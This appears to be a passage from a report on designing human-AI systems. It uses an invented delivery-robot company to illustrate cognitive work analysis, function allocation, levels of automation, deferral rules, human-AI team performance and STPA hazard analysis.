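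Cognitive work analysis instead begins with what the system is for and what limits any way of achieving it. According to the National Research Council's *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007), this approach grew out of efforts to make nuclear power plants safer. Accident investigations had shown that operators often faced situations that the designers had not anticipated, with displays and procedures that did not help. The analysis has five phases:

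| Phase | Takes in | Produces | Example for the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | The system's purposes, resources and surroundings | A map that links purposes to equipment | A safe crossing depends on seeing traffic, which depends on the camera and the light |
| Activity analysis | Situations that recur in this setting | The decisions that each situation requires | At a kerb beside a van, is the hidden part of the road clear? |
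| Strategies analysis | Those decisions | Different ways to reach each one | Move for a better view, wait, or take another route |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | The strategies, and limits on who can carry them out | The people and machines that could do each piece of work | Software or a supervisor could choose the new route |
| Actor competencies analysis | The demands found in the earlier phases | The abilities that people and machines need | Supervisors must notice on video that a van hides traffic |

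The map in the first phase is an abstraction hierarchy, which usually has five levels. From top to bottom, they describe the system's purposes, its priorities, its processes, the capabilities of its equipment, and physical details such as size and location. The team can read down the map to see how the system achieves a purpose, or up to see what a piece of equipment is for. If a camera fails, the team can use the map to find the purposes it served and check whether anything else serves them.

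In the second phase, analysts often use a "decision ladder", a template of questions such as what is going on, what the options are and whether the current action is working. They wait until the fourth phase to ask who will answer these questions. This helps prevent a latent functionality gap, because every decision is listed before anyone assumes that the software will handle it.

The fourth phase covers who could do the work, and there is often more than one possibility. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* gives the invented example of an ambulance service whose software sends the nearest crew trained in resuscitation to a heart attack. A dispatcher who isn't too busy might also send a closer crew with only first-aid training, to help until the others arrive. The dispatcher couldn't do this if the screen only let them accept or reject the software's choice.

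The last phase distinguishes between automatic skill, rule-following and knowledge-based reasoning. A supervisor may recognise an empty road at a glance and follow a rule for a locked gate, but has to reason about what a robot should do when it meets a carnival procession. Each of these three ways of working needs different training and a different display.

All this takes a lot of effort and may not lead to a design. Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, say that cognitive work analysis often has to be combined with other methods before it yields one. A smaller company might prefer the method in the SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), which came out of a European aviation project. Teams without human-factors specialists can use it to describe the existing tasks, divide the work, and then look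 for risks in that division. The consortium hopes to achieve 80% of the results for 20% of the cost, though this is a slogan, not a measurement. It warns that the method may need changes for an entirely new system like the grocery company's.

### Fourteen questions about brittle AI

The general methods were not designed with learned components in mind, and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* concedes that it is still unclear how well cognitive work analysis can account for them. Cummings's fourteen considerations, in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, are more specific. She gives them as a single list, but they fall roughly into four groups:

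| Purpose | What the team should settle |
|---|---|
| Find where the AI is brittle | When, where and how it fails; which real-world constraints cause this; how context matters in each place of use; whether the requirements should state an acceptable level of uncertainty |
| Find the new human work | Which tasks brittleness creates; how time pressure affects people's decisions; when people can make up for the AI's weaknesses; whether they can help detect attacks without becoming overloaded |
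| Decide what people need to see | How brittleness affects trust and how to restore it; whether the AI should explain itself to its actual users; when to reveal its reasoning and limits, and at what cost; where the competence of both person and AI ends |
| Decide where to add redundancy | How to weigh the AI's brittleness against human bias when assigning roles; whether people and AI should form complementary teams, with backup for critical decisions |

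The answers affect one another. Suppose the team learns that a sticker on a road sign can mislead its software. The team could ask supervisors to look out for stickers, but each call would take longer and each supervisor could look after fewer robots. It could display the software's reasoning, but supervisors would need time to read that too. Adding a second sensor might cost less than either, and the team can find out only by considering the options together.

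Cummings presents these considerations as areas that need attention. She hasn't tested whether teams that use the list write better requirements, and a team could easily write something under all fourteen headings without learning much. The list is most useful as a check on the interviews. If no interviewee has mentioned tampering, for example, the analyst knows to ask.

### The envisioned-world problem

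New technology changes what people do, what counts as expertise and how things go wrong, so it is hard to know which of an analyst's findings about present work will still hold. Researchers call this the envisioned-world problem, and Woods and Dekker (2000) described it in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*.

The supervisor in the interview, for example, knew the streets of her two robots, but with seven robots she may not.

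Miller and Feigh give four reasons why predictions about work with a future system tend to be poor. The system could change the work in several different ways, and people's ideas about it may contradict the research. These ideas are also vague about the daily work, and the system's advocates are too confident that it will have only the effects they intend. Miller and Feigh cite an American air traffic control project that took 14 years, cost 5 billion dollars and never went into service. They blame a narrow focus on technology and a failure to define the future work. They may be right, but a project of that size could also have failed for other reasons.

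Their solution is to envision the future work before the technology, starting from constraints that will probably persist. A radio signal to Mars will take at least four minutes each way, whatever software the astronauts have. For the grocery company, traffic speed and mobile network delay are such constraints, but supervisors' current level of trust in the robots isn't. Miller and Feigh recommend prototyping the work as well as the tool. The company should therefore set up a mock office where one person handles seven robots, instead of showing people a single screen and asking what they think.

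Before the software works, the company can study how supervisors respond to calls from the robots by having a hidden person play the part of the machine. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study. A colleague in the next room decides when each "robot" calls, while the supervisor believes that software is responsible. This can show whether supervisors understand the calls and how long they take to answer. But the real software may not recognise things that the colleague does, such as a cyclist towing a trailer, so the study can't show how often the software will fail. Any failures the colleague invents may also be the kind that people make rather than the kind that software makes.

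A simulator lets the company try things too dangerous to try on a street, such as a speeding car at dusk or seven calls at once. It can also give every supervisor the same crossing, which makes comparisons easier. But it contains only the hazards somebody thought to program, and the supervisors know nobody will get hurt.

Once a prototype works, the company can introduce faults on purpose. It might smear the camera lens, delay the video by two seconds or make the software report high confidence on roads that are not clear, then see whether supervisors notice. This is a good way to study known weaknesses, but it reveals little about unknown ones, and faults that come too often keep supervisors unusually alert.

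To see how supervisors change over time, the company still needs trials with the finished system and checks after release.

### Evidence that the methods work

Poor requirements probably harm projects. The National Research Council cites a 2006 report by the Standish Group, a research firm, which found that only 34% of technology projects in the United States succeeded. Incomplete requirements were the most common cause of failure, at 13.1%, followed by lack of user involvement, at 12.4%. But these figures don't show that interviews or cognitive work analysis would have prevented the failures.

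The best evidence for cognitive work analysis comes from experiments on displays. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* reports that people perform better with displays based on some of the framework's concepts than with conventional ones. The paper relies on a 2002 review by Kim Vicente, who wrote one of the standard books on the framework, so an independent review would be more convincing. The experiments also tested only displays, which are one product of the analysis.

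Beyond that, the evidence is mostly case reports. In one, analysts used parts of the framework to specify how planners and software should work together on military transport schedules. The software's proposals were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. When planners could adjust the software's assumptions and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have alone. Other teams have used the framework to design crews for surveillance aircraft. These cases show that the analysis can change a design, but not that a good designer would have failed without it. Nobody had yet demonstrated the framework on the kind of human-AI system the 2023 paper proposes, in which people and machines reorganise their work as events unfold.

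MITRE's evidence also comes from a system that already existed. In 2017 its researchers used the ten themes to evaluate a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. They made two useful discoveries. Tasks started by the software appeared on the operator's list with no reason given, and a vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed. McDermott and colleagues also admit that developers rarely use the published guidance on human-machine teaming when they design operational systems, which limits how much anyone can learn about its effects.

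In a stronger test, several teams would design the same system, half of them using one of these methods, and researchers would compare how well operators perform with each design. This would be expensive for a whole system but not for a single requirement. The grocery company could give half its supervisors the ten-second replay, show all of them the same recorded crossings, and count how many unsafe crossings each group refuses.

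## Dividing the work between people and machines

Before the company tests a replay on its supervisors, it has to decide whether they should judge crossings at all. Deciding which tasks go to people, which to machines and which to both is called function allocation, and engineers have argued about how to do it since 1951.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the future of air traffic control. One chapter listed eleven things that either people or machines did better. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine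 tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. An engineer who took the list literally would assign each task to whichever does it better.

Parts of the list are out of date. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) pointed out that computers had already overtaken people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces. Fitts's group had expected such changes and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do. Fitts later said that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list".

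De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as an explanation of why designers have automated what they have, though they don't claim that it tells designers what to do next. It works fairly well as an explanation, since companies mostly automate a task because a machine does it faster, more cheaply or more precisely. But de Winter and Dodou acknowledge that the list has no place for a task that neither people nor machines do well. Neither BlueCruise nor its drivers were good at watching for a stopped car while travelling at 70 mph in the dark, and comparing them would only have shown which did it less badly.

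The list is still useful for ruling out poor assignments of work. For example, a supervisor watching delayed video should not time gaps in the traffic if the robot can measure them. The textbook writer David Meister called the list "a useful starting point (but only that)", which seems about right.

The rest of the 1951 report has held up better than the list. It urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. It warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose their skill in manual control, and it recommended giving operators something active to do to keep them alert. Bainbridge became known for similar warnings in 1983.

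### What automation does to the rest of the job

The main objection to the list is that giving a task to a machine also changes the work around it. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

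In the grocery company's invented figures, for example, automating the easy decisions makes each remaining one slower. A supervisor needs 20 seconds for a decision under "confirm every crossing" but 40 under "ask when unsure", because someone who no longer handles the easy crossings has to work out what is happening on the street.

Giving work to a machine does not necessarily leave the person with less to do. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", according to which an organisation uses any improvement to do more work at a faster pace.

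*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* adds that the better performer can change from one moment to the next. In field studies of hospitals and emergency services, people stepped in and out of each other's roles as the situation required. A fixed list can't allow for these changes, and the paper predicts that tasks will move between people and machines more often as their abilities overlap.

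De Winter and Dodou reply that such theories never specify whether to automate a particular function. The complaint is fair because the company has to buy a camera and write a job description, and advice to foster good teamwork isn't specific enough to guide either. The team can use both approaches if it provisionally divides the work between people and machines, lists every new task this creates for people, and then checks whether they can do those tasks too.

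### Automating some functions and not others

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes a scale of ten levels of automation for decisions, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. "Confirm every crossing" is at level 5. "Ask when unsure" has no single level, because the robot's score determines who decides.

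Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with part of this problem in 2000 by applying the levels separately to four functions. A system gathers information, analyses it, decides what to do and then acts, and a designer can automate each function to a different degree. Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, treats the model as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far, with the effects on people's performance as the main test. For the robots, it shows where the two designs differ:

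| Function | Ask when unsure | Confirm every crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Robot | Robot |
| Analyse whether the road is clear | Robot, with the supervisor's help if the score is low | Robot and supervisor |
| Decide to cross | Robot, or the supervisor if the score is low | Supervisor |
| Cross the road | Robot | Robot |

Bradshaw and colleagues object to levels of every kind. They argue that it isn't always clear which of two machines is "higher", and that levels lead designers to think of work as a sequence of steps when much of it happens at the same time. They also point out that a 2012 US Defense Department task force recommended abandoning the debate over how to define levels. Still, the four functions are a convenient way to describe a design and allow researchers to compare experiments.

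Those experiments mostly suggest that more automation helps while it works and does more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the degree of automation (DOA). With more automation, people performed better and had less work in routine use, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine use and −0.34 after a failure.

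Performance after a breakdown suffered most when the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them. An aircraft's ground proximity warning is safer in this respect because it alerts the pilots and leaves the response to them. The SafeTeam Consortium credits it with dramatically reducing crashes into terrain since the US Congress made it compulsory in 1974. A machine told to "ask when unsure" chooses the action itself whenever it is confident, while one told to "confirm every crossing" leaves the choice to a person.

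This evidence is limited. At most six of the 18 experiments are relevant to that line, and most participants across all 18 were students. The meta-analysis also used only the rank order of results, so designers can't use it to estimate how much performance will fall with each extra step of automation.

Professionals in a realistic setting may behave differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) varied how much help a computerised procedure system gave expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They found no sign of the trade-off in the operators' performance. In a separate exchange with another researcher, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results can't predict how people will perform in them.

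Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study did not really test the lumberjack effect. A valve in the plant failed, while the procedure system meant to help the operators kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and perhaps too few crews to detect a difference. The operators' ratings of their own experience fitted the effect.

The reply is convincing about the valve. If a robot's software warns of a stuck wheel, more automation will probably help the supervisor, because the fault is in the wheel. The supervisor's dependence on the software does harm when the software itself is wrong, for instance when it misclassifies a cyclist as a parked bicycle. But finding a flaw in a test of a theory does not support the theory, and Wickens and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to complex work.

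### Skill, uncertainty and expertise

Cummings divides work by the kind of thinking it needs. She starts from three types of behaviour that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described. Skill-based behaviour is nearly automatic, such as holding an aircraft level by correcting small errors. In rule-based behaviour, a person has to choose the right procedure and follow it, as when a pilot sees an engine warning light and looks up the steps in a manual. In knowledge-based behaviour, no procedure fits, so the person uses a mental model to find a plan. Cummings adds expertise, the judgement that people acquire by using their knowledge in very different conditions. In her view, a pilot who has handled many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown the same number of hours without a failure.

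As uncertainty rises along this scale, the case for full automation gets weaker. Skill-based tasks are the best candidates, if sensors can reliably detect the errors to correct. Some driverless mining trucks follow their routes so exactly that they wear ruts into the road, and engineers have to add randomness to their driving. At the other end of the scale, Cummings would leave judgement to people and let computers search, filter and organise information for them.

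A single event can involve both work that suits people and work that suits machines. When US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines in 2009, the captain decided to land on the Hudson River, a decision no procedure could have made for him. Meanwhile, the aircraft's computers trimmed it and calculated the best gliding speed, which is hard for a pilot to maintain by hand.

Cummings wrote in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers for the time being. That part of her argument is out of date, because AI agents now complete software tasks that take skilled people hours, and few of those tasks can be done by following a set procedure. Her argument about uncertainty still holds. Recognising a clear road is a simple perceptual skill for a person, and in good light the robot can do it too. In low sun, the camera can no longer supply the information the robot needs, so the same task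 is no longer a good candidate for automation. The company should therefore allocate the work separately for each condition.

### Working out who depends on whom

Johnson, Jonker and colleagues (2014) developed coactive design, a method for designing robots that work with people. It starts from how the people and robots depend on each other. IHMC (2017), the Florida institute where several of the method's developers worked, distinguishes required dependencies from opportunistic ones. A dependency is required if one party can't do the job without the other, and opportunistic if that party could do it alone but would do better with help.

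The team starts the analysis by listing the tasks and the abilities each one needs. It then rates each party that might do a task on whether it can do the task reliably, do it unreliably, contribute only with help or not do it at all, and rates the other parties on whether they could help. Finally, for each dependency it intends to support, the team derives requirements for observability (what each party must be able to see), predictability (what it must be able to expect of the other) and directability (what it must be able to tell the other to do). These three qualities also appear among MITRE's themes.

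For one crossing, with the robot doing the task and the supervisor helping, the analysis might look like this:

| Task | Robot | Supervisor | Resulting requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| See approaching traffic | Can do it, but not reliably in low sun or beside a parked van | Could make it more reliable, if the video shows more than the software uses | *Observable:* the screen marks any part of the road the camera can't see. *Directable:* the supervisor can move the robot along the kerb |
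| Judge whether the gap is long enough | Can do it reliably once it has detected the traffic | Can't help, because the video is delayed | *Predictable:* the robot never starts in a gap shorter than its crossing time plus two seconds |
| Cross the road | Can do it reliably | Can't steer in time, but can cancel before the start | *Observable:* the screen shows when the robot is about to start. *Directable:* a cancellation takes effect within half a second |
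| Get clear of an obstruction halfway across | Can't choose a way out alone | Must help | *Observable:* video shows both kerbs and the traffic. *Predictable:* without an answer in three seconds, the robot returns to the kerb it came from |

The last row contains a required dependency in the most dangerous place, the middle of the road. The dependency is less dangerous if the robot can return unaided, although the way back may also be blocked. The dependency in the first row is opportunistic. If the supervisor is busy, the robot can stay at the kerb, and the worst outcome is a late delivery.

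The second row also rules out relying on supervisors to judge the gap under "confirm every crossing". They appear to be judging it, but the delay prevents them from doing it well. The company should tell them to check whether the robot has missed anything and leave the timing to the robot.

The method depends on accurate ratings. A team that overestimates its software will write "can do it reliably" in the first row and see no reason to let the supervisor move the robot. The table would then contain the kind of latent functionality gap that Cummings describes. To prevent this, each rating should refer to a measured limit or a dated assumption.

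### Passing a case to a person

When either the robot or the supervisor could decide, the company needs a rule for choosing between them. Selective prediction bases the choice only on the software's confidence. Learning to defer also accounts for how likely the person is to get that case wrong. Engineers train the system on examples that include both people's decisions and the correct answers, so that it learns where people tend to fail.

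The basic rule is to pass on a case when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

Expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose the company values the average unsafe crossing at 1,000 points of harm, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the road in front of the robot is unsafe. If the robot crosses anyway, the expected loss is 10 points. A supervisor who refuses 95% of unsafe crossings would let through the other 5%, so the expected loss falls to 0.5 points. Asking costs 1 point in working time and delay. The total of 1.5 is far below 10, so the robot should ask. (This ignores the small cost of refusing safe crossings.)

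The robot can also stay where it is until the road clears, or take another route. If waiting costs 3 points, the choices compare as follows in four invented situations:

| Situation | Cross | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 chance that the road is unsafe | 10 | 1.5 | 3 | Ask |
| 1 in 2,000 chance | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 | Cross |
| 1 in 100 chance, with glare that makes the supervisor miss 95% of unsafe crossings | 10 | 10.5 | 3 | Wait |
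| 1 in 100 chance, with a queue that raises the cost of asking to 12 | 10 | 12.5 | 3 | Wait |

Without the option to wait, the rule sends the robot across the road in the last two situations, in glare because the supervisor can't see either, and in the queue because the supervisor is busy. If a system can only choose between the machine and the person, the machine takes more risks when the person is overloaded. This is particularly bad because many robots may be requesting help due to a problem affecting the whole district, such as a power cut.

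The penalty for asking is also hard to set. Each call delays every robot behind it in the queue, so a rule that ignores those delays will send too many calls. The company could make the penalty rise with the length of the queue, but only if a robot that doesn't call waits instead of crossing.

The other difficulty is that automation changes which cases reach the person. Suppose supervisors refuse 95% of the unsafe crossings in a test. The danger is obvious in nine out of ten unsafe crossings, and they refuse 99% of those. In the rest, a van or the sun hides the danger and they refuse only 59%, which gives an average of 95%. If the software learns to handle the obvious cases itself, it passes on mainly the hidden ones, and the supervisors now miss about 41% instead of 5%. They are as good at the job as before, but the test measured them on a mix of cases they no longer see.

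A larger share of the cases that the software passes on are dangerous, so supervisors have more reason to look carefully. But they also get less practice with ordinary roads, where they learn what normal traffic looks like. The company should therefore measure supervisors' performance on the cases they receive, and do so again after each release, because retraining the software changes which cases it passes on.

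### Do people and AI do better together?

On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, according to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination also tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task.

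A person and a machine together can do worse than the better of the two alone, even when each knows things that the other doesn't. Suppose the software misclassifies 50 of 1,000 recorded roads, a supervisor misclassifies 100, and both are wrong about 20 of the same roads. They disagree about 110 roads, with the software wrong about 30 and the supervisor about the other 80. Someone who always knew which to believe would make only 20 errors. If the supervisor makes the final decision and follows the software in a random half of the disagreements, there will be 75 errors, compared with 50 for the software alone. A supervisor improves on the software only by overruling it mostly when it is wrong, which people find difficult.

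Cummings was more hopeful about teams. She describes a 2005 chess competition in which two novices with three computers beat grandmasters who had one computer each. She also cites an experiment by her own group in which a person coached an automated system that controlled several robots in a search. Together they did up to 50% better than the system alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that the competition is mostly of historical interest. The search experiment is more relevant to robots, but the 50% figure compares the team only with the machine, and it comes from a task in which the person could give general guidance instead of approving one decision after another.

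The AI systems in the meta-analysis are now old, and better systems could change the result in either direction. Better explanations from an AI might help people notice its errors, but if the AI is nearly always right, people have fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In a later experiment by Shaw and Nave, people accepted wrong answers from an AI more than half the time, which gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

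So adding a supervisor won't necessarily make the grocery company's crossings safer. The company should compare the team with the software alone and the supervisor alone on the same recorded roads. It should also keep separate counts of unsafe crossings allowed and safe crossings refused, because the two errors do very different amounts of harm.

### Leaving nobody to take over

A designer can also remove the real-time human task altogether. Around 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, let some employees use prototypes that drove themselves on highways. The employees were supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but recordings showed that they soon turned to other things. Google gave up on handing control back to a driver and set out to build a car that could do all the driving in the conditions it was designed for.

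The decision not to rely on a driver made the machine's job much harder. The car must detect a stopped vehicle at any speed it is allowed to travel, and must bring itself to safety when something fails. It needs better sensors and a narrower domain than a level 2 car. Ford could sell BlueCruise across a whole country's mapped highways, while Waymo had to begin with parts of a few cities.

In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a driver with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars were involved in far fewer crashes that caused injuries, including crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers work for Waymo, and such comparisons depend on estimates of the many minor crashes that human drivers never report.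 Those estimates matter less for crashes that cause serious injuries, which are more likely to be reported.

Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to show much about deaths. At roughly one death per 100 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as ordinary traffic would have a 57% chance of covering that distance without one. The study also compares Waymo with ordinary drivers, not supervised automation, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from removing the need for a human to take over. Waymo's cars differ from a Mustang Mach-E in almost every other way, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate that effect either.

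Remote assistants still answer questions from Waymo's cars, although a car doesn't need an answer within seconds to avoid a crash. This work suits people far better than watching a quiet road. But as the power cut in San Francisco showed, a car that waits safely for an answer can still endanger others if it is blocking a fire engine.

The grocery company could similarly let the robot cross without human approval, but only when the robot's own score was very high. Otherwise, the robot would wait or take another route. Supervisors would plan routes and rescue stuck robots.

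With the invented figures for the software, one answer in 2,000 is wrong at a threshold of 0.999. If 120 robots each reach 50 kerbs a day and the software answers at 60% of them, about two robots a day will start an unsafe crossing. "Ask when unsure" would lead to the same two unsafe crossings at that threshold, because its supervisors never see the roads that the software is confident about. Removing the supervisors' decisions therefore loses less protection than it seems to, and it avoids the unsafe crossings that supervisors would have approved.

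The robots would have to wait at the other 40% of kerbs, though, and waiting is only safe if the software is designed to recheck the road carefully. In the same figures, 3 of the 80 unsafe roads that the software had taken for clear got a score above 0.999. If a robot checked such a road ten times, and the errors were independent, it would have about a one in three chance of setting off at the wrong moment. In practice, glare or a parked van will often cause the same mistake each time, so the company has to test the whole wait at the kerb, not just single images.

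Two unsafe crossings a day is too many in any case. Until the software improves, the company could limit unsupervised crossings to places with pedestrian signals. For other roads, it could keep "confirm every crossing" or refuse deliveries that require crossing them. It would lose some customers, but its supervisors would have fewer crossings to check and more time for each.

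## Analysing how human and machine errors combine

However the grocery company divides the work, some crossings will depend on both a robot and a supervisor, so the company needs to know how their errors could combine. Engineers traditionally use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the parts of a system and work out how each might fail. For example, the camera might break, a wheel might jam or the mobile link might drop. FMEA suits parts that break or wear out, but it misses accidents in which every part does what its designers specified, as in the BlueCruise crashes.

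*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents of this kind. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed, which it detected with sensors on its legs. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the computer's workload. The software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had failed.

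A system can also be unreliable without being dangerous. A robot that stays at the kerb all day because its camera is broken is useless but fairly safe. One that drives out in front of every cyclist with a trailer may be working as it was trained to. In a 2018 presentation, INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, lists FMEA as the tool for finding faults like the broken camera, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as the tool for finding dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault.

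### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA from the idea that safety is a control problem. People and machines have to keep a system out of dangerous states, and an accident means they failed to, whether or not anything broke.

In the first step, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss when conditions around the system are at their worst. For the grocery company, the main loss is an injury, and the main hazard is that a robot is in the path of a vehicle that can't avoid it. Analysts leave causes such as "broken camera" and "distracted supervisor" off this list because starting with the causes they know may make them overlook others. Reversing the hazard gives the first safety requirement, that a robot must never be in the path of a vehicle that can't avoid it.

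The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Every controller gives commands, receives feedback and acts on a picture of the situation, which analysts call its process model. For a person, this is a set of beliefs. For software, it is a set of stored estimates. Under "confirm every crossing", the structure looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What its process model must get right |
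|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Sets shifts and delivery targets | Delivery times, incident reports | How long supervisors need for each decision |
| Supervisor | Approves, refuses or cancels a crossing | Video, the software's score | Whether traffic is approaching |
| Robot's software | Drives, stops or turns back | Camera images, wheel sensors | Whether traffic is approaching |

Analysts can also use the diagram to find where two controllers may give conflicting commands. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) calls this a tug-of-war. In the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, an automatic system wrongly detected that the nose was too high and pushed it down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Similarly, a supervisor might order a robot back to the kerb just as its software drives it forward,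 out of the way of a car. The company has to specify which command takes priority.

In the third step, analysts take each command and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen:

| | Robot's software: "drive forward" | Supervisor: "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | Doesn't drive on when the robot is standing in the road and a car is coming | Leaves a robot blocking a dropped kerb while a wheelchair user waits in the road |
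| Command given | Drives into the road when a cyclist is approaching | Approves a crossing when a cyclist is approaching |
| Wrong time or order | Starts when the gap in traffic is nearly over | Approves after the scene on the video has changed |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Stops halfway across | Doesn't apply, because an approval is a single command |

Errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to prevent because people and AI can act at such different speeds, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

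Analysts keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard already exists. For example, "the robot drives out in front of a cyclist" stays on the list even though a supervisor has to approve the crossing first. Removing it would mean assuming that the supervisor always catches the error, and the analysis should examine that assumption.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The controller may have broken down or followed a bad rule, or its process model may be wrong because feedback was late, misleading or missing. Feedback was missing in the Uber crash described in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, where the safety driver got no alert that the vision software was performing poorly.

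Analysts also look for commands that were safe when someone gave them but not when the machine carried them out. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker who locked a military aircraft's bomb bay door open while he worked in its path. Someone in the cockpit ordered the door to close, but nothing happened. Several hours later the worker released the lock, and the door closed in response to the earlier command, killing him.

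### Why a person gives the unsafe command

STPA treats people much like other controllers. *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) criticises the STPA handbook for giving analysts little guidance on how people perceive and act. The handbook does list common problems, such as confusion about which mode the automation is in, but it recommends asking a human-factors expert for help.

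France, in *Engineering for humans*, her 2017 thesis at MIT, proposed an extension that engineers could use themselves. It has three main questions:

1. How did the person choose the action?
2. What did the person know or believe about the system?
3. How did the person come to believe it?

France and others at MIT, working with General Motors, tried this approach on an automated parking system. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) considers a driver who does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may believe the system is on because they missed or misunderstood the change when it switched itself off. Another driver may wrongly expect the system to brake. A third may understand what the system is doing and still not brake, perhaps because they don't realise the pedal works during automatic parking, or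 because they are giving the computer another moment to react. A louder alert would help only the driver who missed the change.

In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied the extension to Air France flight 447, whose autopilot switched itself off when a speed probe iced over. They wanted to understand why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate to pilots. Knowing this is more useful to a designer than a verdict of "pilot error", because a designer can change what the pilots see.

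Green and colleagues also counted the unsafe actions they could identify in four versions of the parking system:

| What the system does | Driver's unsafe actions | Computer's unsafe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Also brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Also changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Also detects and responds to obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

More automation gave the computer more ways to cause a hazard but hardly changed the number of ways the driver could cause one. This is evidence against the assumption that every task a machine takes over removes a source of human error. It doesn't show that the most automated version is the most dangerous, because the counts are of kinds of error, and some kinds may almost never happen.

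### One crossing in low sun

Suppose a robot waits at a kerb under "confirm every crossing", with the evening sun low behind an approaching cyclist. The unsafe action is to drive into the road as the cyclist approaches. This could happen because glare hides the cyclist from the camera while the software's score stays high, at 0.99.

The supervisor's unsafe action is to approve the crossing. France's questions help explain why she might. She has two other robots waiting, and if she refuses, the robot will only ask again. She believes the road is clear because the video shows it empty. She also believes the software would give a low score if it couldn't see properly, because the last 300 approvals caused no trouble and nobody has told her that glare can leave the score high.

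The two errors have the same cause. The supervisor's video comes from the same camera as the software's image, so the company has two checks on the crossing but only one view of the road. The supervisor treats the score as a second opinion, and the software treats her approval as permission to go. The analysis yields a requirement for each of them and another for the link between them:

| | Requirement | How to test it |
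|---|---|---|
| Robot | It stays at the kerb when glare hides any part of the road from which a vehicle could reach it during the crossing | Shine a lamp into the camera at different angles |
| Supervisor | She refuses at least 95 of 100 unsafe crossings in glare, with the software's score on the screen | Mix recorded crossings in glare into an ordinary shift |
| Link | Either the software or the supervisor has a source of information about traffic that glare does not affect | Blind the main camera and check whether one of them still detects a cyclist |

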